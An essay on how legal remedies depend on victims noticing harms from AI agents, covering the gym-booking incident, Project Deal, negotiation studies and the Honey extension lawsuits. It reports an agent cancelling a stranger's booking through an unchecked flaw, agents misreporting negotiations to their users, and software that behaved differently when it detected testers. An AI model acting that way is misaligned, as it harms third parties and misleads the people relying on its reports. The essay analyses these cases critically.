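# Who notices and pursues harms done to AI agents and the people they act for

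## Why the law depends on victims who notice and claim

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking or negotiating, whereas a chatbot only answers. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When an agent serves its principal badly or harms someone else, the law mostly leaves the matter to whoever lost out. That person has to notice the loss, work out who caused it and bring a claim before a court will act. This arrangement is much older than AI, but agents strain it because people delegate tasks so that they can stop watching them.

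Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) traces Australia's first known autonomous AI hack to a request to book a sold-out fitness class. Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian AI company, was using Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people direct an AI model by chat message. The agent found a way to book classes far beyond the gym's normal limit. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the original ABC News report, in which Bird asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent answered that the booking software never checked who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. The cancellation went through, which moved Bird up to third.

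Bird told the agent to put the other customer back. It could not, and according to Men's Fitness that customer would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue. (A later Axios piece has the stranger losing a place in the class itself; the fuller accounts agree that it was a place on the waiting list.)

That customer would have trouble finding out. People on waiting lists often get no place, and a vanished booking looks like a glitch or one's own mistake. Bird had the agent write to the software company about the flaw, but in none of these accounts does anyone tell the displaced member. The cancellation happened in April 2026 and became public only in August, according to a BBC report that Sigmalive republished as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. ABC News named neither the gym nor the software company, so even a member who read the story would struggle to tell whether it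 was about them.

The story rests on Bird's word and the agent's messages to him, and some of Schneier's readers doubted it because Bird works in the business. Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency took it seriously enough to respond the day after ABC News published it. The agency treated it as specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its goal by a shortcut its user did not intend (ASD, 2026). Even if some details are wrong, only Bird could have reported the harm, and he had gained from it.

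The gym member was a stranger to the agent. A principal can be in a worse position to notice harm, because the harm comes through the same software the principal relies on to report what happened. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists this information asymmetry among the old problems of delegation, along with loyalty and the limits of an agent's authority. Kolt also suspects the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) may fail with software that makes decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale.

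An agent can fail its principal by steering, which means favouring products or sellers for reasons other than the principal's interests. Steering might cost each principal a few dollars a month. Lawyers and economists call a small loss spread across many people a dispersed harm.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

The classic account of how an injury becomes a legal dispute comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the process into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they decide that an experience has injured them. They blame when they attribute the injury to someone's fault and believe that something might be done about it. They claim when they ask for a remedy from whoever they hold responsible. If the response is a refusal, a partial offer or a long silence, there is a dispute, which may eventually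 reach a court.

Felstiner and colleagues use shipyard workers as an example of people with an "unperceived injurious experience". Men who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that ten years of the work would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a recognised disease, and a ground for compensation, only when the workers stopped seeing bad lungs as part of the job. A worker who then held the employer or the insulation manufacturer responsible had moved on to blaming.

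Injured people drop out at every step. Some never notice the injury. Others notice it but blame nobody, or blame somebody but complain only to their friends. Drawing on earlier studies, Felstiner and colleagues argued that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most drop out early. They suspected that naming, or recognizing the injury, is the critical step, but admitted that it is hard to study because asking workers about their symptoms changes what the workers perceive.

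They saw two ways around that difficulty, and both are relevant to AI agents. An outsider who inspects loan documents can identify house buyers with unfair contracts, whether or not the buyers have noticed anything. An outsider can also reason from totals. If 30% of people exposed to a given level of radiation will develop cancer, and only 10% of an exposed group know they are sick, then another 20% are sick without knowing it, even if nobody can yet say who they are. Both methods require records that a single victim seldom has.

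If a shopper's agent pays $54 for something on sale elsewhere for $50, the shopper can't recognize the injury without knowing about the $50 offer, and finding such offers was the agent's job. People can miss even losses they have every chance to see, as some did in Project Deal, an experiment in which AI agents bargained on participants' behalf.

It is also hard for victims to know whom to blame. The fault might lie with the company that sells the agent, the developer of the model, a seller who paid for favourable treatment, or the shopper's own vague instruction. The possible culprits were much the same after the gym incident. "Software is not a legal person," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News, and The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* found little settled law on which of the people and companies involved would be responsible. Some companies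 are already encouraging customers to blame themselves. In November 2026 the US bank Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

Felstiner and colleagues concluded that legal reforms such as small claims courts, fee waivers and legal aid favour people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it, because these reforms help at the last step, making a claim. A free court would not help the shopper who thinks $54 was the going price.

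### The arithmetic of small losses

Suppose that an agent steers each of its million principals, once, into paying $4 too much, that the company behind the agent keeps the difference, and that every principal finds out. Getting the $4 back would take letters, an evening or two, and probably a filing fee, and any one of these would outweigh the $4. This is a negative-value claim, meaning a valid claim that costs more to bring than it can recover. A sensible person would not pursue it, and if all million principals make that choice, the company keeps $4 million.

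The same claims are worth pursuing as a group. If one action for everybody costs $1 million, $3 million remains, or $3 per person, provided the money reaches them.

Now relax the assumption that everybody notices. Economists who study deterrence, a line of work that goes back to Gary Becker in the 1960s, compute what a wrongdoer should expect to pay as a product:

expected payment = harm × chance that the victim notices × chance that a victim who notices pursues it

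If victims have a 10% chance of noticing a harm and those who notice have a 50% chance of pursuing it, the wrongdoer pays 5 cents for each dollar of harm (0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05). This assumes that every claim succeeds; if claims might fail, the chance of winning must be multiplied in too. In the example, 100,000 principals notice, 50,000 of them claim, and the company pays out $200,000 and keeps $3.8 million. If it cares only about money, it will do the same again next year.

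A court could restore deterrence by raising the award. If only 5% of victims claim successfully, the court would multiply damages by 20 (1 divided by 0.05). Each successful claimant would then receive $80 for a $4 loss, and the company's total bill would return to $4 million. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that courts should set punitive damages by this rule.

This rule is neat but hard to apply to harms that people rarely notice, because the court has to know the chance of noticing and nobody counts the harms that go unnoticed. If the true chance is 1% instead of 10%, the right multiplier is 200 and the award for a lost $4 is $800. US courts would probably resist so high a multiplier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, though it left some room for higher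 ratios where the loss is small or hard to detect.

The multiplier is supposed to correct for people who don't claim, but it also changes how many do. People who would not claim $4 may well claim $80. If all 100,000 who noticed now claimed, the company would pay $8 million, twice the harm. A multiplier also doesn't help when there is no chance that anyone will notice the harm.

Raising the two probabilities is therefore more promising than raising damages. Doubling the chance that victims notice deters as much as doubling the damages, and it also brings compensation to people who would otherwise get none.

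### Card disputes, the cheap remedy that already exists

Shoppers do have one remedy that costs them almost nothing, the chargeback. A cardholder tells the bank that issued the card that a charge is wrong. The bank investigates and, if it agrees, takes the money back from the merchant through the card network. The cardholder needs no lawyer and pays no filing fee, so even a $4 claim can be worth a few minutes. TechRound cites a Mastercard report with a forecast of 324 million chargebacks a year by 2028, up 24% from 2025, before the full effect of shopping agents.

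Whether the remedy covers a bad purchase by an agent is much less certain. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group for retail banks, held a symposium on the question and concluded that existing consumer protections have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the protections murky. Much depends on the card, as speakers at a banking conference pointed out (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

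US law covers credit and debit cards in separate statutes. The debit card statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, does not count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or code to whoever made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop honouring that person's payments. If a shopper types a debit card number into an agent, the bank may therefore treat whatever the agent buys as authorised. PYMNTS notes that the bank can see what the agent spent but not what the shopper asked for.

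American Express has responded by promising to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with it. JPMorgan Chase has instead begun to block agents from shopping with credit cards that its customers give them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

Suppose that the law settles all this in the shopper's favour. The remedy would still begin with somebody reading a statement. Under both US statutes the customer generally has 60 days to report an error, counted from when the bank sends the statement on which it first appears. That works well enough for a charge from a shop the customer has never heard of, or for a sofa that never arrives. It works badly for the $54 purchase. The statement lists the right merchant and the right amount, and nothing on it gives away that the same thing cost $50 elsewhere. Overpaying is not a billing error anyway.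 (The gym member had even less to go on, since nobody had charged them anything.)

On 22 September 2026, a group that included NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for shopping agents. The group warned that the technology was moving faster than consumer protections and that customers did not know whether they would be protected or whom to turn to if something went wrong, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

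One risk the banks list is that agents may steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. Banks earn money from cards, so they are not neutral about rival ways to pay, but the point seems right to the extent that agents choose how to pay. An agent that steered a user this way would remove the remedy before anything had gone wrong, and the user would find out only when trying to dispute a charge. The banks want to discuss with policymakers a duty to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, and more transparency about how agents decide. Such disclosure would help victims identify who was responsible for a harm (blaming), but it would help them recognise the harm (naming) only if somebody read it.

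### Who else could notice and pursue

Lawyers distinguish private enforcement, in which victims sue and keep the damages, from public enforcement, in which a government agency acts and any fine usually goes to the state. An agency can open a case without waiting for a victim to complain, but whether it does depends on its budget and on politics. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI providers, describes "complete political gridlock in Washington". He thinks firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general", enforcing the law on the public's behalf for private gain. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is more cautious in the same piece. He says courts will probably not hold AI makers liable without fault, so claimants would have to prove negligence while the standards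 of reasonable care are still forming.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, said that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). That position helps a victim who already knows of the harm, but someone still has to discover it first.

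There are three serious candidates for the work that individual victims leave undone: monitoring agents, regulators and collective claims.

A monitoring agent is software that watches transactions on someone's behalf for signs of harm, and it may also file claims. Few people would spend an hour checking whether a $54 purchase should have cost $50, but software might do it for a fraction of a cent. To do this, it needs the transaction records and some idea of what a fair price would have been. It also cannot sue in its own name. Courts require standing, meaning that whoever sues must have suffered an injury the court recognises, so the claim has to be brought in the name of an injured person.

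Regulators can demand records that no customer could get, and they can compare thousands of customers at once. These are in effect the two methods that Felstiner and colleagues described for finding injuries that the injured have missed.

A collective claim, called a class action in the US, is one legal action for many people with similar claims. It deals with the cost of suing, unless the contract forbids it, which the Supreme Court allowed in its 2011 *Concepcion* ruling. It can also help with noticing, because one alert victim may be enough for everybody. If each of a million principals had an independent one-in-a-million chance of spotting the overcharge, the chance that at least one would spot it is about 63%. That figure depends on the chances being independent. If no single receipt can reveal the overcharge, all million principals will miss it for the same reason.

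The best way to judge which of these works, and when, is to ask in each case who noticed the harm, who could pursue it and who received the money. In the fitness class case, Bird noticed the harm because the agent told him. The displaced member might have had a claim against somebody, but would first have had to learn of the cancellation. No report mentions anyone being compensated.

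## Project Deal: bargaining losses that people did not notice

Bird's agent had a cancelled reservation to report, but an agent that merely bargains badly has no such event to report. It comes back with, say, a bicycle and a price, and its principal has to judge from those whether it did well. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that people find this hard.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what bargaining style. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, an office messaging service, and could not ask their principals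 for advice or approval along the way. (One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.)

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know that the models differed, and they learned which market was real only after completing a survey at the end. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people swapped their goods accordingly. Nobody therefore lost money to a weaker model, and the losses are what the people Haiku represented would have lost if a mixed market had been the real one.

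### What the weaker model cost

Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could estimate how an item's price changed depending on which model was selling and which was buying. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold and paid $2.45 less when it bought. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price ($12) and about an eighth of the mean ($20.05).

In one case the same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $65 through Opus and for $38 through Haiku. The $27 gap is ten times the average, so few sellers should expect to lose that much.

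Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the two groups of deals involved different goods. According to the blogger dgallitelli's summary of the experiment's technical appendix, Haiku sellers averaged $18.84 from Opus buyers, slightly more than Opus sellers did, which would be odd if the goods were alike.

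Some of the differences may be due to chance. The p-value in the table below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item, when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
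| Price of the same item, when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |
| People who ranked their Opus market above their Haiku market | 17 of 28 | 0.345 |

Anthropic found no evidence that participants did better by telling their agents to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in the interview, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. It seems that participants with the weaker model could not make up for it by giving firmer instructions.

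### What the participants noticed

Survey participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning an even deal. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06.

Participants ranked the four markets after seeing everything they had bought and sold in each, without knowing which model had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

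Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. This is a fair reading, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on prices. With 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is consistent with both chance and a real preference for Opus (the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer it runs from about 42% to 76%). The fairness scale may also hide losses. If its two ends stand for buyer and seller, someone who overpaid for a lamp and sold a bicycle for too little would average near 4. Some of the 11 who did not favor Opus may have had good reasons, since an agent can get poor prices and still find the one thing its principal really wanted.

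The sample is narrow. The volunteers were colleagues at an AI company, trading mostly cheap things with one another, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates might be too high if Opus agents were also better at picking which deals to pursue. Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth having. dgallitelli notes that Anthropic did not register its analysis in advance or release the data.

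### Seeing a loss takes a second price

Anthropic could see the loss because it could compare two sales of the same bicycle, made in the same week by different agents, which no ordinary seller can do. It also knew which agent had made each sale and could average over hundreds of deals.

Participants had little chance of working out from prices alone which agent was worse, even with all four sets of results in front of them. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average (p = 0.011). That p-value implies that the gap between an item's two prices had a standard deviation of about $9. A single seller would need to sell roughly 25 items, once through each model, to distinguish a $3.64 gap from noise. Participants made between five and six trades each in the real market.

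A monitoring agent that reads one person's receipts would have the same difficulty. For groceries and other standard goods, it could look up what other people paid, and outsiders have exposed price differences that way. But it would have no matching price to check for a second-hand bicycle.

Researchers can produce many comparison prices by having agents repeat the same negotiation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine models as buyers and sellers and had them negotiate over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and property, at five budget levels. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. To measure how much money a weak agent loses for the person it acts for, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

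Against a strong seller, weak buyers paid between 1.1% and 2.1% more than a strong buyer did. Weak sellers lost more, taking in 9.5% less on average, and the worst of them, GPT-3.5, took in 14.1% less. Expensive property dominates these averages (the mean payment was about $1.4 million), so the percentages may not carry over to everyday shopping. They are consistent with the finding in *Project Deal* that a weaker model costs its principal money whether it is buying or selling.

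A principal could easily catch some of the failures in this benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over budget in about 12% of cases, which would show on the bill. A principal who checked only that the purchase was within budget would miss other failures. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, some agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price.

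These models are old now, but newer ones still differ in how well they bargain. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each run a simulated business for a year and are scored on how much of the bargaining range they keep when buying from suppliers. Accepting the first quote scores 0.50. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81. Specialised training can create a much wider gap. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), training a mid-sized model to sell raised its share of the available surplus from about 5% to 70%. A large merchant could pay for such training, but most shoppers will use whatever agent comes with their phone or browser.

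Sometimes people would need to compare whole markets to notice a loss. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated car rental with language models as the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The contract had a daily rate, plus a refuelling fee and a pre-ticked add-on that an assistant could cancel online. Half the renters received an assistant. Huang and Xiao ran each market in two versions, one with sellers' prices and fees frozen and one in which sellers could respond.

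Across 30 markets, assistants with authority to cancel the add-on saved the renters they acted for $13.70 a day when sellers did not adapt. Once sellers adapted, mainly by raising the daily rate, the saving was $8.70. A renter could see neither saving, because each is a difference between two versions of the same market. The $5 drop is a loss only compared with a market where sellers never react.

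Spending by renters who never had an assistant rose by only $0.38 a day, which is indistinguishable from zero, so they did not appear to pay for everyone else's savings. That is reassuring, but it depends heavily on the set-up. The simulated renters read the contract terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field studies find that 0.1% to 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement. In a version with simple programmed renters and sellers, renters without an assistant paid $3.60 a day more.

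### When a worse bargain is a legal wrong

If the bicycle's owner had really sold it for $38 and later found out about the $65, there would still be nobody obvious to sue. The $27 would have gone to the buyer, who would have done nothing wrong by accepting a good price. Courts ordinarily ask only whether both sides freely agreed to a price, not whether it was fair. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court held that a tobacco buyer who had heard of peace with Britain did not have to tell the seller, although the news was bound to push up the price. The Court also warned each side not to mislead the other.

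Deception can turn a loss into a wrong, and agents sometimes mislead the people they act for. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, some with a simulated user whom the agent could consult. The agents with users earned 13.7% more, but in about 13% of the runs with users, the agent misreported the negotiation to its own user. One agent told its user that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. The rate of misreporting ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in *Project Deal*.

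The users could not see the exchange between the two agents, so they could not tell when their own agent misreported it. A monitoring agent with access to both conversations could, by checking the agent's report against what the other side wrote, and it would not need a second price to compare. (Pan and colleagues did much the same, with another AI model as the judge.) These checks would not find many bad bargains, because misreporting had essentially no correlation with how much the agent earned. Most users with a loss would have no lie to cite in a claim, and those who could prove a lie might not have lost anything.

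Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. An agent that steers or misleads consumers against their economic interests is likely to break the law, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* notes that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover and that the business may have to compensate consumers.

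A breached **duty of loyalty** is another possible wrong. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have violated the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first. Now change one fact, so that the agent never finds the $425 offer. The shopper has the same receipt and is out the same $25, but nobody has been disloyal. (A human agent also owes reasonable care, but overlooking one offer would seldom breach it.)

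Comparing against a second price reveals the $25 loss in both versions, but to tell the versions apart, someone needs to know which offers the agent found and who was paying the company behind the agent.

The law also probably does not impose a duty of loyalty on AI agents yet. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in *Designing Loyalty* that the law treats software as an instrument of its user, so the software cannot owe a duty. They think judges are unlikely to place one on developers either, because legal agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They want Congress to create the duty by statute, as the draft AI AGENT Act partly would. Van Loo (2026) suggests in *Consumer Agents* that the law should perhaps hold some consumer agents to a higher standard than ordinary sellers, because people may trust the agents too much or be unable to judge their performance.

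Even with such a duty, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because most breaches would do harm that is spread across many users and that they don't notice. A duty of loyalty wouldn't have helped the people Haiku represented anyway, because Haiku was worse at haggling and nothing suggests that it was serving anyone else.

A **false claim about the agent's quality** would be easier to prove from results like Anthropic's. If a company advertised that its agent bargains as well as any on the market, and its own tests showed otherwise, the tests would be evidence against it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought broadly similar cases. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay over exaggerated claims for an "AI lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

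This route doesn't depend on customers noticing anything, because a regulator can compare the advertisement with the test results. But the company must have made a claim specific enough to be false. Vague praise such as "shop smarter" probably wouldn't qualify, and a company that said nothing about bargaining would be even safer.

### The case for leaving it alone

People had unequal bargaining skills long before AI. Some enjoy haggling while others would rather pay the asking price, and wealthier people can hire good lawyers and estate agents. The law doesn't correct for these differences. If it did, almost any sale could lead to an argument about what a better negotiator would have got, and the buyer of the $38 bicycle might have to pay the seller more despite having done nothing wrong.

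The people Haiku acted for may also have been better off than with no agent at all. The goods were things people wanted to get rid of, and $38 for a broken bicycle is better than keeping it. In Anthropic's survey, 46% said they would pay for a service like this. A weaker agent can even be the sensible choice. Someone who makes ten purchases a month and overpays by $2.45 on each loses $24.50, which is less than they would spend on a stronger agent that costs $30 a month more.

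Another argument is political. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, recall Friedrich Hayek's defence of markets, in which prices emerge from countless decisions and no one controls them. They add the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's observation that this makes market outcomes easier to bear, since there is nobody to blame. They think AI pricing weakens the argument, because somebody does control the system. *Project Deal* falls somewhere in between, because no one set the price of the bicycle, but a single company supplied both agents and decided by lot who got the weaker one.

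The case against compensation seems right. A person who got a worse price without any deception, disloyalty or false claim has lost money but has not been wronged, and the money went to another customer who is equally innocent. But the argument that people can choose a cheaper, weaker agent assumes that they know it is weaker. Someone who hates haggling can bring a friend along to buy a car, but the people Haiku represented had no reason to think they needed help. Competition also won't drive out bad agents if customers can't tell which ones they are.

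Published bargaining tests would help with these losses more than lawsuits would. But the tests would have to cover the kinds of seller people actually meet, because in *E-Commerce Bench* a model's rank could shift by as many as 13 places out of 18 depending on how the supplier behaved.

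## The Honey browser extension: a harm exposed by a video

PayPal faces lawsuits from people who say that its shopping tool, Honey, cheated them for years. A YouTube video drew wide attention to the practice. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, nobody had wronged the people Haiku represented.

Honey is a browser extension, a program that runs inside a web browser. When a shopper checks out at an online store, Honey offers to try coupon codes or to pay some cash back. PayPal bought it in 2020 for about $4 billion, when it had roughly 17 million monthly users. It is free for shoppers because stores pay it a commission on sales. Honey is much simpler than an AI agent, but it also acts for shoppers while earning its money from sellers.

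### How a commission changes hands

Online stores pay commissions to people who send them customers. A YouTuber who reviews monitors, for example, might put an affiliate link containing their unique ID under the video. When a viewer clicks the link, the store saves the ID in a cookie, a small text file in the viewer's browser. If the viewer buys something before the cookie expires, which can take from one to 90 days, the store reads the ID and pays the YouTuber. Commissions can reach 40% of the price, according to the creators' *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026).

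Viewers may click several people's links before they buy. Most stores use last-click attribution, which gives the whole commission to the owner of the last link clicked. The creators accuse PayPal of exploiting this rule by having Honey fake a last click at checkout.

In December 2025, an expert working for the creators bought the same Dell cable twice to test this. In one purchase, the complaint describes these steps:

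1. The expert clicked an affiliate link belonging to Justin Tech Tips, a YouTube channel about computer hardware. Dell's site saved a cookie that named the channel.
2. The expert put the cable in the cart. The cookie still named the channel.
3. Honey offered cash back, and the expert clicked to activate it.
4. Honey sent the browser back to the Dell page it was already on, in a way that made PayPal look like the source of the visit.
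5. The cookie now named PayPal. The expert paid, and Justin Tech Tips earned nothing.

When the expert bought the cable without Honey, the channel earned $2.45. This is only one pair of purchases, made for one side of a lawsuit. It shows that the channel went unpaid for the purchase with Honey. The cookie suggests that PayPal got that commission, but only Dell's or PayPal's records could confirm it. The expert had also asked for cash back, so Honey was offering something in return. The creators say that until early 2025 the same thing happened when Honey found no coupon and the shopper merely closed its pop-up.

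No one involved in such a purchase has much reason to be suspicious. The shopper pays the same price, and the store expects to pay someone a commission anyway. The creator sees only the sales that the store has credited, so a diverted sale looks the same as a click that didn't lead to a purchase. Justin Tech Tips has about 10,000 credited sales a year and would hardly notice if a few dozen others went uncredited.

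### What shoppers say they lost

Shoppers' separate complaint is that Honey didn't find the best discounts. *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026) reports that Honey's website promised "the biggest savings", but its agreements with stores suggested that the stores controlled which codes it offered. A shopper who trusted Honey would stop looking for a better code and, if one existed, lose the difference between the two discounts. As with the $54 purchase, the receipt wouldn't show the loss.

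British users sued in California on behalf of a group their lawyers estimated at millions of people. Judge P. Casey Pitts dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. The users had asked for the commissions Honey earned, but they could not connect those commissions to anything they had lost, and they had received some benefit from their purchases. They have appealed, according to MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026). In March, Pitts let most of a separate class action by American shoppers go ahead, according to the Daily Journal's *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser* (2026).

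### Who knew before the video

MegaLag, a New Zealand YouTuber, published "The Honey Influencer Scam" in December 2024. Creators sued PayPal within about a week. Black reports that David Gallo, the lawyer for the British shoppers, said his firm learned of the problem only after the video.

A few people had noticed earlier. Rakuten Advertising is an affiliate network, which connects stores with creators and passes on commissions. According to the trade publication PPC Land's account of the complaint, emails between Rakuten and PayPal show that Honey was breaking the network's rules as early as July 2020. Rakuten still kept Honey on its network until January 2026. This may be partly because networks earn money from the affiliates they police.

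At least one victim, Linus Media Group, had also noticed. The Canadian video company had run about 160 segments sponsored by Honey. It dropped Honey as a sponsor in 2022 over the lost commissions, but explained why only in a post on its own forum. PPC Land instead dates the split to after MegaLag's video. A victim who notices a harm helps the other victims only by suing or by making the problem widely known.

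The stand-down rule requires an extension to leave a creator's cookie alone if the shopper arrived through that creator's link. Affiliate networks test whether extensions comply. The complaint alleges that Honey followed the rule mainly when a user looked like a tester. Honey allegedly stood down if the account was less than 30 days old, if the user had fewer than 65,000 reward points, or if the browser held cookies from an affiliate network's professional tools. Ben Edelman, a researcher whose tests the creators cite, called this "Honey's Dieselgate", a reference to the Volkswagen software that cut a car's emissions during official tests.

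### Penalties that paid no creator

Three networks acted against Honey within ten days in January 2026, PPC Land reports. Rakuten expelled Honey on January 12, cutting it off from about 2,000 stores. Impact.com suspended its account. Awin, through which Honey reached more than 16,000 stores, confirmed breaches of its policies and suspended payments. By May, Honey had adopted new stand-down software and was back on Rakuten's network. All three networks have let it keep operating.

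Shoppers and stores did Honey more damage by leaving. It had about 20 million users on Google's Chrome browser before the video and about 12 million a year later. The number of partner stores fell from roughly 35,000 to 28,000 by August 2026. Apple was one of the stores that left, and according to MegaLag, it had brought Honey more shopping traffic than the 27,000 smallest partner stores combined. Honey will reportedly stop supporting the Firefox browser in December (Cubbins, 2026, *PayPal Honey reportedly ending Firefox extension support in December*).

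PayPal told a trade outlet that the code behind the stand-down problem dated from before it bought Honey, and that it had discovered the code only recently and switched it off. It also said the code seemed to affect less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic. But PayPal says Honey supports billions of shopping trips a year, and 0.1% of a billion is a million. Most shopping trips probably don't start from a creator's link, so the share of creators' sales affected could be much higher. MegaLag says PayPal could change the rules on its servers at any time, and that in 2023 Honey ignored stand-down for nearly everyone. PayPal's claim that it discovered the code only recently is hard to reconcile with Rakuten's emails, if the creators describe them correctly.

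### Proving an injury without the records

The creators' first serious obstacle was standing, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a court can remedy. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed their case on 21 November 2025 because they had not shown standing. She wrote that the complaint did not establish that they "were in fact entitled to those commissions", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025).

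The creators had left the terms of their contracts with stores out of their complaint, so PayPal could argue that any loss came from the last-click rule, which it did not control. They also had not shown that Honey took a commission from each of them. PayPal held many of the records that would settle that question, and a court can dismiss a case before the claimants have seen such records.

Freeman allowed them to try again. The new version, filed on 5 January 2026, quotes contracts with Dell, Amazon and other stores that promise the commission to the owner of the last link a customer follows to the store. It also includes the two cable purchases and a statistical argument. If Honey diverts a share *p* of a creator's sales, and each sale is independent, the chance that it has diverted at least one of *n* sales is

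1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The creators estimated the risk from the popularity of Honey and of different browsers, then ran 1,000 simulations of a creator with 100 sales. Every run included at least one lost commission, which implies that *p*, the chance of losing the commission on any one sale, was probably 6% or more. Their conclusion holds even if *p* is only 1%, because the smallest of the creators had about 600 sales and would still have a 99.8% chance of losing at least one commission.

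PayPal replied that averages cannot give anyone standing. Freeman rejected this argument on 22 June 2026 in the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She explained that the Supreme Court decisions PayPal cited were about people who predicted a future injury, whereas the creators alleged past losses that one company had caused in the same way each time. PayPal also argued that affiliate IDs were only "short strings of numbers or letters", and Freeman answered that one could say much the same of paper money.

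PayPal argued more convincingly that some shoppers buy only because Honey finds them a coupon, so the creator would have earned nothing from them without Honey. Freeman agreed that PayPal might be right but said this affects how much it would owe, not whether the creators can sue. The argument also wouldn't justify taking a commission when Honey had found no coupon.

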